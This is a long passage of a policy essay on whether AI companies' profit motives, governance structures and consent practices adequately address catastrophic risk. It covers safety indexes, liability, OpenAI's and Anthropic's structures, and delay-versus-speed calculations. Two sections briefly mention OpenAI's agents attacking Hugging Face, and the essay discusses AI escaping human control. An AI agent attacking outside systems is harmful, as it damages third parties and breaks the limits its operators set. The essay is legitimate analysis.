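The Future of Life Institute has graded companies' safety practices since 2024. It hopes public comparisons will create "reputational pressure" to counter incentives that reward profit over safety (*AI Safety Index*, 2026). This is the same pressure Amodei relies on, applied from outside. In the summer 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six categories, using public information and the companies' survey answers. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the survey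 (NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*).

The overall grades have risen for some companies:

| Edition | Companies graded | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | C | D+ or lower | D+ or lower | D+ or lower |
| December 2025 | 8 | C+ or C | C+ or C | C+ or C | D or D− |
| July 2026 | 9 | C+ | C | C | F |

The 2024 grades come from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, and the 2025 grades come from Fortune (2025). OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved closer to Anthropic, which is consistent with Anthropic raising their standards. OpenAI now leads in risk assessment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), because it runs a broader set of tests and works with a variety of outside testers. Meta failed in 2024 but rose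 to fourth place by 2026. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the latest edition, so any influence Anthropic has does not reach every competitor.

Companies can also follow one another in dropping restrictions. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military use, which the institute's reviewers identified as a growing risk. People who want democracies to have the best weapons may consider the reversals an improvement.

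The institute organised both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement against superintelligence, so it isn't neutral, and its reviewers may use stricter standards than a typical regulator would. But their verdict on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, is hard to dismiss. They called the efforts of all nine companies "entirely inadequate", NDTV reported. The nine include Anthropic, whose example the others are supposed to follow, which supports Mowshowitz's complaint that even the best performers do poorly.

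The grades also measure policies and procedures better than results. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades do not certify how safely a company's models behave in use. The index ranked OpenAI second when it appeared on 7 July, four days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face.

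## Whether profit and company structure distort decisions about risk

A bad grade can embarrass a company, but it barely changes what the company stands to gain or lose by taking a risk. A developer of advanced AI keeps the profit from a risky step, but if the step ends in catastrophe, nearly all the losses fall on people who never did business with the company.

Economists call such costs to outsiders externalities. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate with a company and refuse its terms, but the general public has no contract with it and so cannot charge it for the danger. Anthropic expects ordinary corporate governance to serve the public less well as externalities grow, and thinks AI's externalities may be larger than any before.

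### What a company can lose

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $50 billion by skipping a safeguard. Skipping it adds a 0.5% chance of $100 trillion in harm, which is roughly what the world economy produces in a year. The expected harm is 0.5% of $100 trillion, or $500 billion, ten times the gain. But the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most 0.5% of $1 trillion, or $5 billion. Its expected net gain is therefore at least $45 billion.

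The company would profit from skipping the safeguard until the added risk reached 5%, when its expected loss would equal the $50 billion. Society would lose once the added risk passed 0.05%. So the company would accept a hundred times as much risk as society would, even if its managers were perfectly rational and knew the odds.

A person or company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders it to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed that judgment-proof parties take too few precautions and engage in dangerous activities too often, because part of the loss will fall on others. Lawyers usually worry about small firms, such as a haulier whose only lorry carries explosives, but a company worth $1 trillion is just as judgment-proof if it can cause $100 trillion in harm.

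The example leaves out the owners' lives. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the founders too, so they have a reason to be careful that the owner of a distant chemical plant lacks. But if seven founders each valued their own life at $10 billion, their expected loss in this calculation would rise by only $350 million. They would refuse the risk only if they also cared about other people's lives, and although many of them may, the profit motive gives them no reason to.

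The company does not collect all the gains either. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, while the rest went mostly to consumers. At that rate, a profit of $50 billion would imply $2.5 trillion in total benefits, enough to make skipping the safeguard worth the risk. But a safeguard usually delays a product by weeks or months rather than preventing its release, and much of what a company earns by being early is business taken from a rival with a similar product. The externality argument is therefore a better reason to expect companies to take too few precautions than to conclude that they should not build AI at all.

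### Liability and insurance

The obvious remedy is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it, which could work for many AI accidents. Dario Amodei fears an attack that hijacks the internet, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A company worth $1 trillion could pay that, so the threat of lawsuits would give it a good reason to prevent the attack, although the victims would still have to prove whose model caused the harm. But nobody could sue if everyone died, and once the harm exceeds the company's total value, liability gives it no additional reason to prevent a larger disaster. Its owners would lose the same amount whether the harm came to $2 trillion or $100 trillion.

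Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way around this limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would impose heavy damages for small accidents that reveal a much larger risk. Suppose skipping the safeguard also brings a 10% chance of a minor accident. If the company had to pay $450 billion after such an accident, its expected payment would be $45 billion. Together with its $5 billion expected loss from a catastrophe, that would cancel its gain from skipping the safeguard.

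The company could afford the damages, but a court would have to award $450 billion for an accident that might have cost a few million. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's loss. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is the kind of warning Weil has in mind, but it did so little damage that even an award of nine times the cost would hardly matter to OpenAI.

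The other common proposal is to require the company to insure against all the harm it could cause. Carelessness would then raise its premium, giving it a reason to take precautions even though its own wealth is too limited to cover the harm. Shavell showed in a 2005 article that this depends on whether insurers can observe the company's precautions. If they cannot, insurance can weaken the company's incentive further, because it no longer risks even its own money. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could give insurers some of this information.

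But no one could sell enough insurance to cover the worst cases. The broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had about $715 billion in capital in 2024, less than 1% of the $100 trillion in harm in the example. An insurer that sold a policy that large couldn't pay the claim either. It would also have no record of past catastrophes to use in setting a price.

Nuclear power faced a similar problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made American reactor operators buy insurance, and they now also contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Together these cover about $16 billion, which is also the legal cap on the operators' liability. If the damage exceeded that amount, Congress would have to decide who pays. The United States relies mainly on licensing and inspection to keep reactors safe, and AI companies would probably need similar oversight for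 any harm they could not pay for.

### Whether revenue and customers make companies careful

Anthropic replies that profit and safety usually go together, because commercial success helps pay for the frontier models its safety research needs. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. The Gates Foundation, one of the world's largest charities, planned to spend about that much in the whole year.

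But revenue pays for safety only if managers spend it on safety. Fortune reported in 2024, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI never delivered the computing power it had promised to its team working on controlling superintelligence. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's revenue was growing fast at the time, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

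Customers give companies a reason to fix faults that affect customers, but much less reason to reduce a small chance of catastrophe. A bank that lets an AI agent move money wants one that follows instructions and does not invent account numbers. Methods that make a model more obedient in a bank may also make it easier to control in general. But while the bank will notice if the agent loses its money, it cannot easily tell whether the same model would help someone make a virus. Even if it could, almost all the benefit of paying extra for a safer model would go to people outside the bank.

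They also punish companies for falling behind. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's revenue still rose 45% in three months. But if customers switch this quickly, a company that spends an extra six months on testing could lose many of them, even if the tests make its next model safer.

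### OpenAI's path from charity to company

If profit distorts decisions about risk, one solution is to have no owners who can profit. OpenAI tried this in 2015, when its founders set it up as a non-profit to counter Google. Its funders had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI says it received only about $130 million in donations. Musk gave $38 million of that, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

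By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing. In 2019 they created a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control. They capped investors' returns, at 100 times the investment for the first round, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could own a stake in the subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had invested $13 billion by 2023.

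The cap limited how much investors could make, but it did little to change their attitude to risk. An investor whose return was capped at 100 times his money still gained from any increase up to that limit, and he still couldn't lose more than he put in. The non-profit's board was meant to supply the missing caution. It could dismiss the chief executive, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not to enriching investors.

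On 17 November 2023 the board used this power to dismiss Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Many employees also had a financial reason to want him back, since they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

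The evidence is mixed on whether Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI was a fight between safety and profit, as people often describe it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, later said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. An outside law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board found a breakdown in trust and concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Both accounts could be true, since a board can lose trust in a chief executive partly because of what he tells it about safety. In either case, the directors had the legal power to remove Altman but could not make the removal last.

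In December 2024 OpenAI proposed making its business a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, it decided to keep the non-profit in control. The restructuring took effect that October. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received the right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

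The restructuring removed the caps on returns. If OpenAI became worth many trillions of dollars, the old arrangement would have given the non-profit everything above the caps, while the new one gives it a minority share. The Foundation can still appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. The attorneys general also insisted that directors consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation may ordinarily balance safety against profit. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, so they largely supervise themselves.

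### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman in 2024. He argued that they had broken a charitable trust, a duty to use donations as the donors intended, and had enriched themselves unjustly. He accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted more than $130 billion returned to the non-profit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the restructuring reversed.

OpenAI answered that Musk's donations came without any promise that it would remain a non-profit. Its lawyers said he had known of plans for a for-profit company since at least 2017, had pushed for one himself, and had registered one through his family office, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, which had created about $200 billion in value for the non-profit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously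 dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. California allows three years to file a claim about a charitable trust and two years to file one for unjust enrichment. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict at once and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. Tom's Hardware reports that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult, because the jury had decided a question of fact about what Musk knew and when.

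The jury never considered whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission, so the verdict does little to settle whether founders may turn a charity into a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It does show that donors are unreliable guardians of a charity. Musk was a co-founder who could spend more on lawyers than almost anyone alive, but he lost because he sued too late. The attorneys general were more effective, since they won conditions without a trial.

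OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but even if he was right, OpenAI's leaders could still have broken their promises.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic began as a public benefit corporation, so it never had to convert from a charity. Its founders thought this legal form was too weak on its own because it lets directors weigh the public interest, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. In 2023 Anthropic gave a special class of stock to a Long-Term Benefit Trust with five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company.

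The trust could at first choose one of Anthropic's five directors, and was later to choose two and then three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic must notify the trust before certain major actions. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, but it can elect and remove directors who have that power.

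Anthropic also included "failsafe" provisions that let sufficiently large majorities of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, in case its design turned out badly. The required majorities would grow as the trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong user loops (2026) later found no mention of this stockholder override in the company's certificate of incorporation, and inferred that it must be in the trust's own unpublished agreement.

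By early October 2026, Anthropic's board had seven seats. The trust had the right to fill four of them, but one of those four had been empty since May. That left three trust directors and three others, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. If the two groups had disagreed over a dangerous model, Dario Amodei would have decided, because the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the empty seat.

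Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Its new structure separates money from votes:

| Holder | Class of share | Share in profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | A | Yes | 49.9% on general matters |
| Company owned by the seven founders | F | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T | No | Elects a majority of the board |
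| Employees other than founders | E | No | Limited matters |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | N | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |

The founders' single Class F share lets them elect every director the trust does not choose. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on a vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust can restrain the founders only while enough employees support it. Employees might instead side with the founders, as OpenAI's employees sided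 with their chief executive.

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good-governance body with little focus on AI safety. Its first trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher. The four current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a physicist who advises the government. They may well be good judges of a crisis, but none has spent a career studying how AI could escape control.

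### What the stock listing changes

The listing brings in shareholders who want profits but gives them little power to insist on them. Anthropic told investors that Class A holders will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company also warned them that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. That warning should make it harder for shareholders to challenge such decisions in court. Investors who might want more caution also have little power. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies, for example, would lose far more from a catastrophe than its stake in Anthropic.

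The bigger financial pressure comes from Anthropic's bills. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). It already had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, for a total of about $250 billion. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, spread over years. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion on its listing page, but it will need much higher revenue or more financing to meet all these commitments. A year's pause now could leave it unable to pay its suppliers, whereas in 2022 it would have made some investors impatient.

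In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company will lose to its rivals if it does not. Amodei wants a rule that would slow this recursive self-improvement for everyone, and the prospectus makes it harder to believe that Anthropic would slow down much on its own.

The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which somewhat reduces their financial incentives. Amodei's 245 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83, so he would keep about $4 billion. Another billion is unlikely to change how someone with $4 billion lives. But the pledge doesn't affect a founder's other reasons for wanting the company to win.

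### Safe Superintelligence and DeepMind

Safe Superintelligence planned to sell nothing at first, so it has no customers or quarterly sales to lose if it delays a model. But its investors, who valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, bought shares in an ordinary for-profit company and will get little back unless it eventually produces something valuable.

The plan also does nothing about the judgment-proof problem. If a company worth $32 billion took the risk in the earlier example, its expected loss would be at most $160 million, compared with $5 billion for the company worth $1 trillion. A small laboratory that could build superintelligence would have less to lose than a large one with profitable products, so its safety would depend even more on the judgment of the people in charge.

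When DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014, they got Google to promise an ethics board. They then spent years negotiating for more autonomy, including a legal structure like a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that May. DeepMind had depended on Google's money throughout. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

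DeepMind's founders were asking Google to keep funding DeepMind while giving up control of it, and they had little to offer in return. They could have threatened to leave, but the computers and the models would have stayed with Google. They would have had a much better chance of getting a binding agreement before they sold the company.

### Why the non-profit lost control

OpenAI is the only one of these laboratories that began as a non-profit, and one case cannot show that non-profits in general are unable to develop AI safely. Its need for capital did the most damage. It raised about $130 million in donations as a charity, while Anthropic raised $141 billion from investors before its listing, roughly a thousand times as much. Once OpenAI decided to compete at the frontier, it needed investors, and it used shares to attract and keep staff. By 2023, investors and staff both had a lot of money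 at stake in the company's growth.

The design made this worse because the board could dismiss the chief executive but could not stop the employees or Microsoft from rebuilding much of OpenAI elsewhere. Other foundations have controlled large companies more successfully. SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* points out that a charitable trust is the controlling shareholder of the chocolate maker Hershey. In October 2025 the foundation that controls the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk forced out the company's chairman and six other directors. Novo Nordisk's employees could not have taken its factories and patents to a competitor. The foundation was unhappy that the company had lost ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, so its intervention showed that a foundation can exert control but gave little evidence that it will use that control to make a company more cautious.

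The choices people made also mattered. The directors gave employees and investors almost no explanation for dismissing Altman, which made it easy to believe they had acted rashly. If they had published their evidence on the first day, they might have kept some of the staff on their side. OpenAI's leaders also chose to stay at the frontier when they learned what it would cost. They could have remained a smaller research group, like Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero. Such a group can run on donations without answering to investors, but it cannot claim that it will be the first to build superintelligence and will do so carefully.

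## The benefits of building, and who consents to the risk

Many people in the AI industry consider the good that superintelligence could do the main reason to build it. Unlike the argument that someone else will build AI anyway, this one would justify building even if nobody else were trying. It depends on how many lives advanced AI would save and whether the people who build it have the right to take the risk on everyone's behalf.

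### What advanced AI could do

Dario Amodei made the case in most detail in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from 2024. He predicted that powerful AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He argues that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive more than half of progress in the field, and that scientists often make them later than they could have. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He thinks AI could do the work of a huge number of expert researchers, and so miss fewer such chances. But he doubts that it could deliver a century of progress in a single year, because cells take days to grow and clinical trials can take years.

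If he is right, doctors could soon prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, reduce cancer deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease and cure most mental illness. People might live to 150. He is less confident about poverty. His "dream scenario" is 20% annual growth in the developing world, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, his starting figure of about $2,000 a person would grow to $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so reaching China's figure of about $13,000 would take slightly more than ten years. He also sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace.

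Sam Altman predicts broader benefits in *The Gentle Singularity*. He expects intelligence and energy to become extremely abundant in the 2030s. With good government, he says, this could in theory let people have anything else they want.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, goes furthest. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, he wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that preventing AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). Another Fortune article questioned whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and raised the lives that AI could end. Murder is the wrong word, because a drug regulator who demands another trial may also cause deaths, but does so to prevent others. Andreessen is right, though, that deaths caused by delay count.

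Many medical benefits do not need superintelligence. AlphaFold, which won its creators a Nobel Prize, predicts the shapes of proteins and does little else. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software that reads mammograms helped doctors find 29% more cancers while cutting their reading workload by 44%. Some benefits need no AI. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year even though cheap nets and effective drugs already exist.

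Amodei imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs and runs experiments, rather than just a better tool. His timetable probably requires one, and slowing human ageing may too, because nobody knows how to do that. But a virtual biologist only has to be somewhat better than the best human biologists, so his essay supports building powerful AI much more strongly than it supports going on to build something far more intelligent.

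### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If advanced AI prevented half of these deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 30 million more deaths, or slightly under 0.4% of everyone alive. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people. So the delay would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.5%.

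| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost in a year's delay | Delay pays if it cuts extinction risk by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54 million | 0.68 points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.38 points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.08 points |

If the risk of extinction is 10% and AI would prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay for safety research is justified if it removes at least about 4% of that risk. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so by his estimates, waiting is justified. If the risk is only 0.3%, a year's delay would lead to more deaths than it could prevent. People with the same ethics may therefore disagree about how fast to build AI only because they estimate the danger differently.

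Counting every death equally favours speed, because most people who die are old. If AI cured diseases without slowing ageing, the people it saved might gain ten years each, whereas extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. Counting years of life instead of deaths would then lower the break-even figure from about 0.4 points to about 0.1. If AI stopped ageing, the old would gain as much as anyone else and the figure would stay near 0.4.

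Counting future generations could change the answer far more. They would still get the cures after a short delay, but extinction would prevent them from existing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has conservatively estimated that 10^16 people (ten million billion) could yet live on Earth. If each counts as much as a person alive today, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by as little as three in a billion. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom also counted people who might live in other galaxies, and calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

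Many philosophers reject this reasoning because a person who never exists is not deprived of anything. But someone who counts the next 8 billion people but no one after them should still halve the break-even figure, to about 0.2 points.

Delay also prolongs other dangers that AI might reduce, such as war and pandemics. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed these accumulating risks against the one-off risk of deploying superintelligence. For example, if other dangers bring a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, humanity should wait until the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. After that, another year of waiting adds more danger than it removes. If research removes only a fiftieth each year, humanity should stop waiting at about 5%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could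 be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people would accept an even higher risk.

### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive now and reaches a very different conclusion from the one in his 2003 paper. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and Russian roulette, and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during surgery but will certainly die without it.

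In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence would either kill everyone at once, with probability *x*, or give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life, which works out at about 1,400 years. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. This startling figure depends on the size of the prize. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that success gave people 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

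That model offers a choice only between now and never. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk by a fixed fraction each year. Another year's wait is worthwhile if the research lowers the risk by more than people lose by dying before a launch that would have succeeded. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, both amounts are about 2 percentage points, so the best delay is short. His formula gives these delays:

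| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

When research is slow, waiting often achieves too little to be worthwhile, and when it is fast, a few years are enough.

Many of these delays are probably too short. Bostrom turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. By his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, less than 0.8% of the population dies each year. The rate is lower because most people are too young to be likely to die soon. With a death rate of 0.75%, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth a year rises from 8 months to about 11 years. The true figure would be slightly lower, since today's population would age during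 the delay.

In Bostrom's more complicated models, dislike of risk lengthens the best delay, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. The prospect of a much better life after superintelligence shortens it. The best delay also varies between people, because a sick 80-year-old has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for better odds. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour speed, because the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain.

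Bostrom suggests being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a finished AGI to study. He acknowledges that the leading companies are now too closely matched for one of them to pause for long by itself. He also warns that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or become a permanent ban.

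Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was appalled by Bostrom's calculation. In *Full speed ahead!*, he complained that it leaves out future generations, people's actual preferences and their consent. He suspects that the average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth a life of 1,000 years, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95% or even 1%. Bostrom has told other readers that, all things considered, he would not endorse a view that counts only existing people, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view. That is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it also means nobody should treat the 97% as an acceptable risk.

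### Whether anyone agreed to the risk

Even someone who is certain that a risky act would benefit people still needs their consent. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates this with a taxi ride. You are riding with your family when a bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. It would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, but at least the driver asked. Häggström writes that Altman has asked few or perhaps none of the 8 billion people whose lives he may be risking.

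According to the consent objection, nobody may expose others to a serious risk of death without their agreement or permission from an authority entitled to give it, and AI companies have neither. Jacob Coxon puts the objection briefly when he accuses the companies of gambling with people's lives. It applies even if the odds are good, just as a financial adviser may not bet a client's savings at the races without permission, even on a probable winner.

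It is hard to say which risks are serious enough to require consent. Everyone who crosses a street creates a tiny danger for others, and if every affected person had a veto, nobody could build a dam or a railway. Häggström accepts both points but notes that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 deaths on average, which is a lot for a single product.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person name the highest risk of extinction they would accept for the benefits of AI, which he calls their Faust parameter. His own is 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because the risks add up. The four American companies counted earlier released 44 major models in 2026. If each model had carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of extinction that year would have been 59%. Such a limit makes sense only as a total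 for the whole industry, and no single company can know how much of it the others have used.

### Driving, flying and dangerous viruses

Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, has proposed a test that does not give everyone a veto. He argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, roughly one person in 6,700, and the victims rarely had a say in who was driving near them. Most people accept this because nearly everyone benefits from roads, and drivers share the risk, must pass a test and usually have to buy insurance. AI developers also share the danger they create, and everyone could benefit from their work. But they don't have to pass a test before training a frontier model, and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within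 a decade comes to about 1% a year, nearly 70 times the risk of dying in a road crash.

Aircraft manufacturers are private companies that endanger people on the ground who did not choose to fly, so private ownership is not in itself the problem. Regulators must certify each design before it carries passengers. For large airliners, they expect a failure that would destroy the aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Even so, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators found that the regulator had left too much of the certification to Boeing. Regulators then grounded the whole fleet, but they could not do the same to an AI that had escaped human control.

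The closest comparison is a private laboratory that works with a dangerous virus, because one accident could kill people on other continents. An American laboratory that wants to keep the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government, accept inspections and have its staff vetted. Few people would let it skip these steps because its founders were careful or a rival was studying the same virus. But even a licensed laboratory has permission only from its own government, and people in India could die if the virus escaped.

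Public ownership does not guarantee consent either. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this very unlikely but wanted it studied further, as Häggström recounts, and the government went ahead with the test in secret.

### Replies to the consent objection

One reply is that people would accept the risk if they understood what they stood to gain. Doctors rely on this kind of hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious patient, but they do so because they cannot ask the patient, whereas AI companies could ask the public. In Bostrom's models, sensible people of different ages and circumstances would also accept different levels of risk, so they would not all give the same answer.

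Another reply is that people consent by using the products. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, about a tenth of humanity. This is good evidence that people value today's AI, but a student who asks a chatbot about her homework has not agreed to the creation of superintelligence. People who refuse to use AI also face the same danger as everyone else.

The best reply is that elected governments know about the warnings and have let the companies continue. Voters choose legislators partly so that they don't have to judge every technology themselves, and most countries never held a popular vote on genetic engineering. But Häggström thinks legitimate consent would require elections in which AI risk was central and voters were well informed, and agreement from a solid majority of the world's population. Few public decisions have met that standard, and no institution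 could organise a worldwide vote.

But legislatures usually give permission by passing a law that sets conditions, as they do for aircraft and pathogens. Congress has not passed such a law for frontier AI, and some of the companies have spent heavily to prevent or weaken rules. A company that lobbies against licensing can hardly treat the lack of a licensing requirement as public approval. The claim of public consent is more convincing for a company that has asked for binding rules and obeys them, but even then it covers only citizens of the country that made the rules.

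Andreessen could reply that people with cancer have not consented to a delay either. Failing to invent a cure is usually less serious than killing someone, and nobody blames a chemist for becoming a teacher instead of looking for cures. A ban is harder to defend because it stops other people from inventing the cure. Societies do accept delayed cures when they make drug companies prove that a medicine is safe, so the patients' complaint is a good reason to keep delays short and leave medical AI alone, but not to skip the proof of safety.

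### What the public wants

Three polls from 2025 suggest that most people in the United States and Britain would refuse permission on present terms. The sponsors were the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement against superintelligence; ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against superintelligence; and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI.

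| Sponsor | Sample | Position put to respondents | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 American adults, September–October 2025 | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or no superhuman AI ever | 64% |
| ControlAI (poll by YouGov) | 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | A ban on developing AI smarter than humans | 60% |
| Special Competitive Studies Project (poll by Gallup) | 3,128 American adults, April–May 2025 | Rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |

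The 64% includes both people who would never allow superhuman AI and people who would allow it once it was safe. Hardly anyone objects to proof of safety in the abstract, and some respondents might answer differently if the question included how many cures would be delayed. But only 5% in the same poll supported fast, unregulated development, and only 9% in Gallup's wanted faster progress even if it meant weaker rules. Sponsors with opposite aims got similar results, so biased wording is unlikely to explain them all.

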